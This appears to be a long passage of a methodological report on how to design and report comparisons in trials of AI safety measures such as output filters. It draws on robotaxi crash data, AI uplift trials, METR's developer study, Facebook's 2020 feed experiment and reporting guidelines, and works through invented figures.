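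Other companies don't publish their driverless mileage, so their crash rates can't be calculated. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, instead compares the share of crashes that fall into each type. The share in which one vehicle turned across another's path was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. The share involving a single vehicle was also much smaller. An outsider with an AI company's incident reports but not its traffic figures could compare types of incident in the same way. The method can't show whether driverless cars or human drivers crash more often, since a fleet with ten times as many crashes of every type would have the same mix.

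Jang also found three traps in the federal data, each with a likely counterpart in AI incident reports:

- Companies describe driverless operation differently. Waymo enters "None" for the driver, while Cruise entered a remote operator. Selecting only "None" left 455 Waymo crashes and one from anybody else.
- Towing is a poor sign of severity. In 791 crashes only the driverless company's car needed a tow, against 159 in which the other party's did. Companies collect a car that can't restart its automation, even if it has little damage.
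- About half the driverless cars in crashes had nobody inside. The share of crashes with an injury was 28% for driverless cars and 66% for human drivers, but it was 44% for driverless cars with passengers. Empty cars thus explain about 42% of the gap.

A language model sorted the crash descriptions, which the companies write. In 26 crashes, the damage showed that the driverless car had hit the other vehicle, but the model classified only 7 of them that way. Jang concludes that the model was biased towards the companies' version of events, so he used the recorded damage to decide which car had struck the other. Evaluators who use a model to classify AI developers' own incident reports are likely to see the same bias.

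After a 2024 meeting in Washington, researchers from universities, insurers and the industry wrote the RAVE (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation) checklist to set common rules for these comparisons. Its fifteen recommendations cover the quality of the data and methods, openness about both, and the interpretation of results. Much of it would also apply to chatbots, but AI operators would first have to publish a measure of use equivalent to mileage.

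A fair benchmark can still be low. Streetsblog NYC's *report waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) accepts the IIHS results but objects to the standard because American drivers are so dangerous. The average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. If sober and attentive drivers in the invented city had 4 crashes per million miles on the robotaxis' roads instead of 5.6, the robotaxis would be 30% safer than those drivers, compared with 50% safer than the average driver. The average driver is the right comparison for estimating what happens when robotaxis replace ordinary journeys, but a regulator deciding how safe a robotaxi ought to be could reasonably ask for the sober and attentive driver's rate or better.

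## Comparison conditions that change during a study

A live trial of a safety measure can run for weeks or months, and the comparison condition may change during that time. People in the comparison group may get the measure themselves (contamination) or be affected by it through people who have it (spillover). The developer may update the model or its filters, or usual practice may change everywhere at once. Some of these changes bias the estimate of the measure's effect, while others leave the estimate correct but change the question it answers.

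The next table applies each change to Deployment B, where the new filter cuts harmful responses from 80 to 20 per 1,000 risky requests. Researchers have randomised B's users. The figures, again invented, are averages over the whole study.

| Change during the study | Comparison group | Filter group | Measured reduction | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 20 | 60 | |
| A quarter of the comparison group gets the filter | 65 | 20 | 45 | Bias |
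| Reviewers learn from what the filter catches and protect everyone better | 70 | 20 | 50 | Bias |
| Attackers whom the filter stops switch to unfiltered accounts | 90 | 20 | 70 | Bias |
| A model update reaches both groups halfway through | 65 | 15 | 50 | New question |
| The same update reaches only the comparison group | 65 | 20 | 45 | Bias |
| Every operator adds protections halfway through | 60 | 17.5 | 42.5 | New question |

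Contamination is the easiest of these to correct. If a share *c* of the comparison group gets the measure, and it works equally well for everyone, the measured reduction is the true one multiplied by 1 − *c*. Here that is 60 × 0.75, or 45, so researchers who know *c* can divide 45 by 0.75 to recover the 60. No such formula exists for spillover, which can shrink or inflate the measured effect, and researchers rarely know how far it has spread. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues that social media easily violates the assumptions behind randomised trials, especially when the outcome is an effect on society as a whole, and recommends combining trials with observational evidence.

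### Keeping the comparison group clean

Much of the practical knowledge about these problems comes from uplift studies, which test whether access to AI helps people do a task. In those studies AI is the treatment, whereas in a test of a safety measure both groups usually have the AI and only one has the measure. Paskov and colleagues' interviews, held in July and August 2025, covered 16 uplift studies, 15 of them randomised, with a median of 110 participants. Some studies limited the control group to basic internet search or other tools without AI, while others gave it human experts or different software. One interviewee pointed out that programmers without an AI assistant still get some help from software, since code editors offered automatic completion before AI assistants arrived.

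The interviews can't show how common each problem is, because only 16 of the 53 experts Paskov and colleagues approached took part, and only one of those worked for an AI company. But the interviewees gave persuasive reasons to expect trouble. One expected far more cheating than in drug trials, because patients in a control group probably can't get the drug, while anyone with an internet connection can open a chatbot. For safety measures, the risk depends on who could obtain the measure. For example, an operator in the comparison group can buy an output filter, while a user has no way to install one for the operator.

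The interviewees suggested lending participants restricted laptops, blocking AI sites on the network, keeping the groups apart through separate schedules or scattered recruitment, and rewarding people for following the rules. They also proposed monitoring the control group and removing anyone who broke the rules. Another idea was an amnesty after the study, when people could admit without penalty that they had used AI and researchers could exclude their data.

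Removing participants who broke the rules can bias the result more than the rule-breaking did. Suppose a control group of 100 includes 20 highly motivated people, half of whom would succeed at the task, and 80 others with a 10% chance. The group's success rate is 18%. If AI makes no difference, the group with AI also succeeds 18% of the time. But if all 20 motivated people break the rules and the researchers remove them, the control group's rate falls to 10%, and AI appears to add 8 percentage points. An amnesty for participants who admit breaking the rules is more useful if researchers use it to measure contamination and keep everyone in the main analysis.

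Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of biology tasks. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers turned off.

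The control group worked on laptops and phones that the study provided. Firewalls on the devices and the network blocked all known AI tools, including the AI summaries on search pages. Participants could read discussion forums but not post, and had no email or messaging apps. The two groups worked in separate spaces. Outside study hours, the ban on AI help depended on participants' honesty.

In an exit survey, 4 of the 76 people in the control group reported using AI, in at most a quarter of their sessions. If these reports are accurate, AI was used in no more than 1.3% of the group's sessions, far too little to hide a large effect. Hong and colleagues analyzed all participants in their originally assigned groups and found that excluding the four changed none of their conclusions. Others may have used AI without reporting it, and the temptation probably grew during the trial, as the control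 group became more convinced that AI would have helped.

Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core tasks. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62), so AI could have more than doubled the success rate or cut it by three-quarters. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but its interval also included no effect. The difficulty of the tasks therefore contributed much more to the unclear result than contamination did.

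The AI group's condition also changed. Its members got GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, and the trial ended on 22 August. This doesn't bias the comparison, because everyone in the AI group got the new models at the same time. But the trial measured the effect of access to whichever models three companies offered over the summer, so it can't isolate the effect of any one model.

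### Updates to the model

Updates can also happen without an announcement. The interviewee who saw more refusals from the same model was planning a cybersecurity study. When planning began, public models would run code and install programming tools, but after the change the team could no longer access the earlier version. The model was the treatment in that study, so the update would have weakened the AI group without affecting the control group. In a trial of an output filter, the same update would affect both groups, and the filter would have fewer harmful answers to catch.

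Paskov and colleagues distinguish updates that reach all participants alike from those that give people different versions at the same time. Only the second kind can bias the comparison. In the table, the update cuts Deployment B's harmful responses per 1,000 from 80 to 50 without the filter and from 20 to 10 with it. If the update reaches both groups, the filter prevents 60 harmful responses per 1,000 before the update and 40 afterwards. The average of 50 is correct for the study period, although the filter's effect was not 50 on any day. If the update reaches only the comparison group, the result is 45, and if it reaches only the filter group, the result is 65. Both of these results mix the filter's effect with the update's.

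When an update reaches users at different times, a safety team can sometimes use the delay to measure the update's effect. Companies often can't give a new product to everyone at once, and one interviewee saw these phased launches as a neglected chance for research. If the order depends on server capacity or geography and is unrelated to users' skill or motives, people who are still waiting make a reasonable comparison group.

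### Facebook's election feed

The best-known dispute about a changing comparison condition concerns Facebook during the 2020 American election. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave randomly chosen users a feed with the newest posts first, while a control group kept the usual algorithm. They ran the experiment with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. According to Princeton University's public-affairs school (Princeton SPIA, 2023), Meta could reject research questions only for legal, privacy or feasibility reasons and could not censor the findings. The chronological feed showed people more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms, but it did not significantly change polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes over three months.

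Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) objected in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that the control feed had changed during the experiment, which ran from 24 September to 23 December. Around the election on 3 November, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to its algorithm to limit misinformation about voter fraud, and the paper on the experiment did not report them. Tech Policy Press' *We Know a Little About Meta's Break Glass Measures* describes them as attempts to slow viral content and step up moderation of inflammatory posts. The public still doesn't know the exact timing and effects of most of them.

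In the original experiment, the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. In a separate dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% during a period that overlapped with the experiment. They concluded that the temporary changes might account for a considerable part of the 40.9% difference.

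A rough calculation shows how much of the gap between the feeds the emergency changes could explain. If the chronological feed's share of untrustworthy content is set at 100, the algorithmic feed's share is 59.1, a gap of 40.9%. If the emergency changes had lowered the algorithmic feed's share by 24% throughout the experiment, the ordinary algorithm's share would have been 59.1 / 0.76, or about 78, and the gap would have been 22%. But if the changes began on election day, they covered only 51 of the experiment's 91 days, and the gap would have been nearer 32%. On either assumption, the ordinary algorithm would still have shown people less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed did.

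The calculation assumes that the changes had no effect on the chronological feed, although users of that feed may have had friends who saw less misinformation and so shared less. It also treats two different measures as equivalent. The original experiment counted posts by users with at least two reports, while Bagchi and colleagues counted links to poorly rated news outlets. They acknowledge this difference, and also that the two periods don't match exactly and that a surge in election misinformation may have affected their estimate.

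Members of the wider research project have since found evidence that the emergency measures had an effect. The Annenberg School for Communication describes a later study in which periods of intense moderation generally coincided with less exposure to misinformation. David Lazer, one of the project's researchers, told Northeastern Global News that the measures "had pretty dramatic effects" but that nobody could say which of them was responsible.

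Guess and colleagues acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have given different results. The project's members have defended its independence. In *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, González-Bailón and Lazer (2025) strongly reject Krause and colleagues' claim that the research gave industry partners control over how to code the variables. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* answers that none of the original publications explicitly mentioned the emergency measures, which raises doubts about the data's reliability and the project's transparency.

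The omission was serious, but it doesn't make the experiment's estimate wrong. Random assignment kept the two groups comparable, so the study soundly compares a chronological feed with the feed Facebook ran in those three months. It is weaker evidence about Facebook's algorithm in an ordinary month, which many readers wanted to know about.

An AI developer could cause the same confusion, deliberately or not, by tightening its filters while outsiders tested a new safety measure. The measure would then look less useful than it had been under the old filters. Registering the study in advance doesn't prevent this, because platforms don't register changes to their algorithms. Bagchi and colleagues point this out and call for independent research and consistent disclosure of major changes. Tucker and Allen (2025), in *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media*, note that experiments on platform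 features generally need the platform's help, which platforms rarely give. An outside team could avoid some of this dependence by placing its own filter between users and a chatbot, but the developer could still change the underlying model.

### When people refuse the comparison condition

Usual practice can also change so much that few people will accept the old version. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had this problem when it repeated a trial of AI tools for programmers. Developers listed tasks from their own open-source projects, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) reports that the first trial, from February to June 2025, had 16 developers and 246 tasks. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer with it.

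METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. With AI, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time (interval: 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less time (15% less to 9% more). METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because more developers now refuse to take part if they must do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30–50% said they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting work that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without.

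Suppose, for example, that AI saves 10% of the time on 60 of a developer's tasks and 50% on another 40, and that all the tasks take equally long without it. The average saving is 26%. If the developer holds back half of the 40 from the trial, the trial measures a saving of 20%. That figure is right for the tasks in the trial, because the developer chose them before randomisation, but it understates the saving across all of the developer's work.

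Dropping a task after randomisation can bias the comparison even for the tasks in the trial. Some of METR's developers were less likely to finish tasks on which they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of them. If they abandoned the slowest tasks, working without AI would look faster than it was. METR judged this problem less severe than the selection of people and tasks.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people from joining. It thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true time saving, which seems likely, but the size of the error is hard to establish. Developers' impressions don't help much, since those in the first trial still believed afterwards that AI had saved them time. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, estimated a speedup of about 20% using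 assumptions deliberately chosen to favour a high figure.

METR is now redesigning the study and has listed six options. Three are experiments: a shorter, more intensive trial, perhaps with better pay; a trial with fixed tasks that developers can't choose; and a trial that assigns each developer to work entirely with AI or entirely without it. The last would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but it would give them a stronger reason not to join and make effects harder to detect. The other three options are observational data, questionnaires and tests of AI agents working alone, which don't require anyone to give up AI but lack a randomised comparison group.

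Safety researchers could face the same difficulty once a measure becomes standard. If most operators come to see an output filter as basic protection, the operators still willing to switch it off for a study will probably be those that benefit least from it.

### Freezing the comparison or letting it move

One reason to freeze the comparison condition is that the filter's effect relative to B's protections has no single value if those protections change every few weeks. The result becomes an average over several versions, weighted by how long each was in use, and nobody can repeat the study. The researchers whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed therefore wanted developers to guarantee fixed model versions for the length of a study and to label every version and configuration clearly. Developers could also let researchers use stored copies in a secure environment without releasing them to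 the public.

The main objection to freezing the comparison condition is that it goes out of date. By the end of a year-long study, operators may have stopped using the protections it started with, so the result would not apply to any choice they face. In a live product, freezing would also deny the comparison group security fixes, and attackers who found a weakness could keep using it. Researchers also cannot hold user behavior constant, because users keep learning how to phrase requests.

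Letting the comparison condition change during the study avoids most of these problems. Both groups receive every improvement, so nobody loses protection by taking part, and the result describes what the filter added under the conditions operators actually had. But those conditions may not return, as in the Facebook experiment, and the company that controls them may have an interest in the outcome. Also, if operators in the comparison group adopt similar filters during the study, a small difference between the groups could mean either that the filter is useless or that such filters have become standard.

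Freezing works best when researchers replay stored requests, because no user depends on the outdated version. In a live trial, it usually makes more sense to freeze only the safety measure, let everything else change for both groups, and record the date of each change. If the developer keeps a copy of the original model, researchers can later run one set of requests through the old and new models, with and without the filter. For B's update, this would give 80 and 20 for the old model and 50 and 10 for the new one. Because the requests are identical, a change in what users ask for can't explain the difference. Rerunning requests this way doesn't work for warnings or human review.

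### A rival's incident halfway through

Suppose that, halfway through the filter study, a rival's chatbot helps someone carry out an attack, and every operator tightens its protections within days. In Deployment B, the number of harmful responses per 1,000 falls from 80 to 40 without the filter and from 20 to 15 with it. The filter therefore prevents 60 harmful responses per 1,000 before the incident and 25 afterwards, an average of 42.5, as shown in the last row of the table.

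An operator deciding today should use the 25 if the tighter protections will last. If operators relax them once attention to the incident fades, the 60 may become relevant again. The 42.5 is the least useful because it depends on when the incident happened. If the incident had come three-quarters of the way through the study, the average would have been about 51, even with the same filter and protections. Researchers should therefore estimate the effect separately for each period, and decide how to divide the periods before they see the results. Each period will have fewer requests, so both estimates will be less precise than one for the whole study.

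Freezing the comparison group's old protections is unrealistic, because few operators would agree to it after an attack and it would expose users to a known danger. The difference between 60 and 25 may also have arisen because news of the attack attracted imitators with different requests. Replaying the same requests through the old and new protections would help separate the effect of the protections from the effect of the change in requests.

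If researchers have randomised whole sites, the incident may affect the groups differently, because operators without the new filter have more reason to tighten their other protections. Suppose sites like B that lack the filter tighten until their rate is 30, while those with it still reach 15. The measured reduction is then 15 instead of 25. That is the right figure for an operator who wants to know how installing the filter will change the harm its users see, including the effect of any complacency that follows. It is biased for a vendor who wants to know the filter's effect with all other protections equal.

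A staggered introduction is even more vulnerable. Suppose Deployment A adopts the filter in the week of the incident, while Deployment C is still waiting. Tightening alone would cut A's rate from 20 to 15, and the filter lowers it further to 8, a total fall of 12. C has no filter, but it has much more room to improve, and its rate falls from 200 to 80. If researchers assume that the incident lowered both rates by the same amount, they would estimate that the filter added 108 harmful responses per 1,000 in A, when it actually prevented 7. Comparing relative changes would also mislead them, because both rates fell by 60% and the filter would appear to do nothing. Researchers can avoid the error by postponing the next adoption until they have measured every site's new rate without the filter, or by randomising users within each site.

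## What a report must say about the comparison

Suppose the filter study publishes only one sentence: "The filter prevented 60 harmful responses per 1,000 compared with usual practice." Readers can't tell which protections counted as usual practice, whether they changed during the study, or whether 60 is an average over very different sites. Medical researchers try to prevent such gaps with reporting guidelines, which are checklists of what a paper or study plan must contain. AI researchers have begun to write their own, but the main ones don't cover a safety measure tested at several developers.

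### What the existing guidelines require

TIDieR, the Template for Intervention Description and Replication, is a medical checklist for describing treatments. SPIRIT covers the plans of randomised trials, and CONSORT covers their published results. Both have 2025 editions. CONSORT-AI extends CONSORT to medical trials of AI systems. STREAM (2025) covers evaluations of AI models, starting with chemical and biological threats. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers 33 guidelines for trials that measure how access to AI affects people.

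| Guideline | What researchers report about the comparison | What is missing for a filter tested at several developers |
|---|---|---|
| TIDieR | Why they chose it, what it contains, who provides it, where, how often and for how long | Software details, such as the model version and filter threshold |
| SPIRIT 2025 | What the comparison group will receive, and why | What each site turned out to have once the trial began |
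| CONSORT 2025 | What both groups received, in detail | Software details, as with TIDieR |
| CONSORT-AI | 14 further items, including the algorithm's version, the policy on updates and how people interact with the AI | The protections around the AI in the comparison group |
| STREAM | How testers carried out an evaluation, in six areas | Randomised trials with people, which it excludes |
| The 33 guidelines | Whether the control group had no tool, a placebo interface, another tool or standard practice, and why | Each site's protections before the study |

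CONSORT-AI has a gap because it treats the AI system as the treatment. In a filter study, both groups have the AI, so readers need to know the AI's version and settings in each group. *Principles and Guidelines* also criticises CONSORT-AI for assuming a medical setting and a treatment that stays the same.

The 33 guidelines come closest to what a filter study needs. They include a template for stating a result, with slots for the people and task, the kind of AI access, the effect size and its confidence interval, the outcome, the counterfactual and the study period. The template ends with a warning that "generalization beyond [scope] requires additional evidence". A version for Deployment B, with 1,000 requests in each group, could read: "For risky requests to Deployment B, the new filter prevented an estimated 60 harmful responses per 1,000 (95% interval 41 to 79), compared with refusal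 training alone, in March and April. Applying this to other models or users requires additional evidence."

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* says that a claim that doesn't fit the template probably overreaches. OpenAI's claim of 65–80% fewer substandard responses to distressed users would not fit, because the company didn't randomly assign users to the old and new models. But the template has only one slot for the counterfactual. Writing "usual practice" there for the filter study would hide that the three deployments started at 20, 80 and 200 harmful responses per 1,000. The study's report would need a sentence for each deployment, and another that gives the average and its weights.

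Some other guidelines also need adapting. One recommends giving both groups the same interface, with the AI features disabled for the control group. A filter on answers can nearly meet this condition, but a warning can't, because it changes the interface. Researchers could show the comparison group a neutral notice of the same size to separate the effect of the warning's content from the effect of any interruption. But the study would then no longer compare the warning with usual practice.

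The 33 guidelines are demanding, and nobody has yet tested whether following them improves studies. The paper argues against adopting only some of them, on the grounds that strength in one area can't make up for a gap in another. That holds for a study's conclusions, but less so for its description. Reporting the model version, for example, helps readers even if the researchers never publish their code.

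### The American guidance on benchmarks

The AI centre at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), then called CAISI, released an initial public draft of *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* on 30 January 2026. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers choosing and running benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions put to AI models, and analysing and reporting the results. Comments closed on 31 March.

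The reporting practices include quantifying uncertainty, sharing the details and data of an evaluation, and qualifying claims. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) supports them but asks for more on reliability. The researchers ran 14 models five times on each task, and recommend that reports show how much each task's result varies between runs. This variation can considerably change the estimate of harm for a filter. Suppose B's filter lets through 20 harmful responses per 1,000 requests on every run. If they come from the same 20 requests each time, the developer can find and fix the weakness. But if they come from 100 borderline requests that each get through a fifth of the time, someone who tried each of those 100 requests five times would get a harmful answer to about 67 of them.

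*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on NIST's draft and in July still linked to the draft's initial version. It doesn't cover adversarial tests of safeguards, trials of AI's effect on people, or how to interpret results, so it gives only general help to people testing a filter.

According to the document, evaluators should always score answers in the same way, but may vary the prompts to find the most a system can do. A filter study could therefore let attackers adapt their requests to each deployment, provided that one judge grades all the answers. Under the same guidance, evaluators should record each adjustment and its effect on the results. In Anthropic's classifier tests, the success rate without classifiers was 14% with one set of attacks and 86% with another, so a report must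 explain how testers chose their attacks.

### Whether checklists improve reporting

Experience in medicine suggests that publishing a checklist isn't enough. Dawson and colleagues screened 4,077 records from July 2020 to June 2022 for plans of primary care trials that compared a complex treatment, such as a new care programme, with usual care. They included 83 plans, 70 for full trials and 13 for pilot or feasibility studies, and sorted them by how well they described usual care.

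| Description of usual care | Plans | Plans whose authors reported using a guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Basic: a label, a reference to clinical guidelines or a simple list | 60 (72%) | 38 of 60 |
| Moderate: some detail on content, provider, place or frequency | 13 (16%) | 11 of 13 |
| Comprehensive: a detailed account of all of these | 10 (12%) | 6 of 10 |

Four of the basic descriptions said little more than "usual care". Others referred to clinical guidelines without explaining what care these recommended, and some listed only what patients would not receive. Only one of the 60 mentioned that usual care differed between sites. Few plans in any category justified the content of usual care, and most of those that did just cited guidelines or current practice. Dawson and colleagues found little evidence that researchers had established what usual care included before starting.

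The review also provides a rough test of whether checklists help. Of the 55 plans whose authors reported using a reporting guideline, 69% had only a basic description, compared with 79% of the other 28. The difference is 9.5 percentage points (95% interval about −10 to 29), so checklists may have helped somewhat or not at all. Comprehensive descriptions were slightly rarer among the plans that used a guideline (11% against 14%). Researchers chose whether to use one, and some may have filled in the checklist after writing the plan. Dawson and colleagues also acknowledge that their sorting was subjective.

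Enforced requirements may work better. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites research finding that journals that required data sharing published more reproducible results. The details missing from a report often already exist, as they did in the unpublished manuals of the smoking trials. A journal or regulator could ask AI researchers to attach each site's configuration records, which would take less work than writing a description and leave less room for vague wording.

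### Standard comparison bundles

Two studies aren't comparable if their comparison groups had different protections, even if both studies fully describe every site. Some researchers whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed therefore proposed standard control and baseline "bundles" for common settings, such as academic research and professional services. A study would also describe the technology or way of working that the AI replaces, and explain how its comparison fits the decision the results should inform.

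Paskov and colleagues report this as an idea for trials of AI's effect on people, and don't specify what a bundle would contain. A bundle for testing safety measures in consumer chatbots might consist of a stored copy of one downloadable model with its refusal training, a named filter on requests at a fixed threshold, and no human review. If two vendors tested their filters against this bundle, with the same requests and judge, a buyer could compare the results directly.

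A study can use the bundle alongside usual practice. Researchers could compare the filter with each site's own protections in a live trial, then replay stored requests through the bundle with and without the filter. If the bundle is the standard package from the earlier example, Deployment A's report would give a reduction of 10 against its own protections and 45 against the package. A's operator needs the first figure, and people comparing studies need the second. Warnings and human review would need a separate trial with the bundle.

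The main objection to standardising comparison bundles is that it favours whatever is easy to measure. Paskov and colleagues raise the same concern about shared libraries of tasks, warning that researchers may converge on "what is measurable rather than what is meaningful". A filter threshold is easier to copy between sites than an experienced reviewer's judgement, so standard bundles would probably leave out human review even where operators depend on it. Vendors would also have a reason to tune their products to catch what the bundle misses.

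*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% tested only known risks defined in advance. In 79%, the main or only measure was a pass or fail rate, which can count an insult and usable instructions for a weapon as one failure each. Only 36 benchmarks distinguished between levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels.

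These findings don't show that standardisation caused the problem. Many separate teams designed the 210 benchmarks, and most still chose what was easy to measure. A shared standard could make that choice harder to reverse, but could also require testers to grade severity, which few now do voluntarily. A second NIST draft, announced in *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), takes a more flexible approach. It helps each organisation design an assessment around its own goals, which should make results more relevant to that organisation but harder to compare with anyone else's.

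Developers might also ignore a standard bundle. In *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who build safety benchmarks. Those working in industry said their companies based decisions on internal red teaming, user logs and feedback rather than published benchmarks. Five interviews can't establish how common this is, but they suggest that a bundle would need a buyer or regulator to insist on it.

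### A minimum description

The following list combines the guidelines and problems described so far. No standards body has adopted it, and nobody has tested it.

1. The comparison condition, and why the researchers chose it.
2. The protections at each site when the study began, with versions and dates.
3. What each group was supposed to receive, and what it actually received.
4. Every change to the model, the protections or the measure during the study, with its date and the groups it reached.
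5. The results for each site and each group in absolute numbers, with their uncertainty.
6. What the researchers withheld, why, and who outside the team has seen it.

The next table fills in the list for the three deployments, with invented details. All three operators compared the filter with their existing protections, because they were deciding whether to add it. They randomised users within each deployment from 1 March to 30 April 2026, then drew 1,000 users at random from each group and counted one risky request per user. One judge model graded all the answers using the same instructions.

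| | Deployment A | Deployment B | Deployment C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protections on 1 March | Model version 4.2 with refusal training; request filter version 3; human review on weekdays | Model version 4.1 with refusal training | Downloaded model from June 2025; no refusal training or filters |
| Requests in the filter group that the filter screened | 985 of 1,000, because of an outage | 1,000 of 1,000 | 1,000 of 1,000 |
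| Requests in the comparison group that the filter screened | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 1,000 |
| Changes during the study | Request filter updated on 2 April for both groups | None | System prompt reworded on 14 April for both groups |
| Harmful responses without the filter | 20 of 1,000 | 80 of 1,000 | 200 of 1,000 |
| Harmful responses with the filter | 10 of 1,000 | 20 of 1,000 | 40 of 1,000 |
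| Reduction per 1,000 (95% interval) | 10 (−1 to 21) | 60 (41 to 79) | 160 (132 to 188) |
| Risky requests per month | 32,000 | 6,000 | 2,000 |
| Harmful responses prevented per month with the filter on for all users | 320 | 360 | 320 |
| Withheld, and who has seen it | Request filter's threshold, for commercial reasons; an outside auditor | Method of refusal training, for commercial reasons; nobody outside the supplier | Text of requests about weapons, for security; a government evaluator |

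Readers can use this table to work out either average discussed earlier, 76.7 for the typical operator or 25 for the typical request. They can also see that the evidence for A is weak, and that the 15 requests the filter missed at A still count in the filter group. The changes at A and C reached both groups and so didn't bias the comparison, but a full report would also give the results before and after each change.

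The monthly figures show why a report should give the number of risky requests alongside a harm rate. Yu and colleagues make a similar adjustment by multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model doesn't refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxicity. The estimated exposure to harm was about six times as high for hate or toxicity, because the share of requests not refused was more than twice as large and the requests were nearly three times as common. The estimate treats every request that the model doesn't refuse as harmful, and assumes that the benchmark's requests resemble real ones.

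The list would have exposed some gaps in real studies. The fourth item covers Meta's 63 emergency changes to Facebook's feed, which the original paper on the election experiment left out. Under the second item, OpenAI would have to state whether GPT-6 Astra's production safeguards were on when it compared the model with GPT-5.6 Sol, and Meta would have to state which version of Llama 3.1 it tested. The publications that Bowen and colleagues surveyed don't specify the Llama version.

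### Secrecy

Developers have commercial and security reasons to withhold these details. A rival could copy a filter's design or learn how much traffic a product gets, and an attacker could use a filter's threshold or a list of successful requests. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees, three were unlikely ever to become public for such reasons. One interviewee complained that a developer's model card often leaves out whether participants had a day or a week for the task, a detail that seems unlikely to help an attacker.

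The interviewees suggested matching the level of detail disclosed to what each audience needs. For the filter study, the public version could describe A's protection as "a trained classifier that screens requests" and give its harm rate. An auditor could see the version and threshold, and a government evaluator could see the requests that got through. The reason for the comparison, the dates of changes and the size of each group could nearly always be public.

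Removing the operators' names would only partly protect them. With three sites in a study, many people in the industry could recognise C from its description as a downloaded model without protections. Attackers who saw its rate of 200 would also know which product to try first. The researchers could delay publication until C had installed the filter, but its rate would still be 40, the highest of the three.

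One interviewee proposed advisory boards of subject and scientific experts, who would independently judge which details are dangerous to publish. Another pointed out that researchers can secure the right to publish by contract, though a team that depends on a developer for access may have little power to demand this. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* asks researchers to disclose any support from AI companies, including free access to a model, and to state who had authority over the study's design and publication. These disclosures reveal no technical secrets and help readers judge why information is missing.

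In May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow it to test their models, including in classified settings (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). The centre had already completed more than 40 evaluations, and developers often gave it models with reduced or no safeguards. This access gives government evaluators the unprotected comparison that outside researchers usually lack, but it helps buyers and other researchers only if the centre publishes something about the results.

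Another approach is to let a neutral body hold the test material. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* describes a programme in which organisations contribute datasets, developers submit models, and NIST runs the tests without letting anyone train on the data. Developers learn how their models compare with others on the same measures. The first tasks cover quantum science, genomics and public safety, so the programme doesn't yet test safety filters. An equivalent for filters would need developers to submit whole systems, including the protections they want to keep secret. CAISI is working with the nonprofit OpenMined on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential, which might eventually make this easier.

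When test questions are secret, outsiders can't check whether they are good. Scale AI, a data company, built a 600-question chemistry benchmark called DualChem with CAISI, which has since been renamed CAISSI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the company withholds the benchmark's data so that models can't learn the answers in advance, which would inflate their scores. An independent reviewer who has read the questions can partly make up for the lack of public access, so under the sixth item a report must state who has seen the withheld material.

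Researchers who withhold one site's results must also be careful how they report the average. If the filter study published an average reduction of 76.7 and the results for A and B, anyone could multiply the average by three, subtract 10 and 60, and recover C's 160. Leaving C out of the average prevents this but lowers the average to 35, whereas leaving out A instead would raise it to 110. A vendor could therefore improve its headline figure by choosing which sites to withhold, unless the report states how many sites it left out and an independent reviewer confirms that the researchers chose them before seeing the results.
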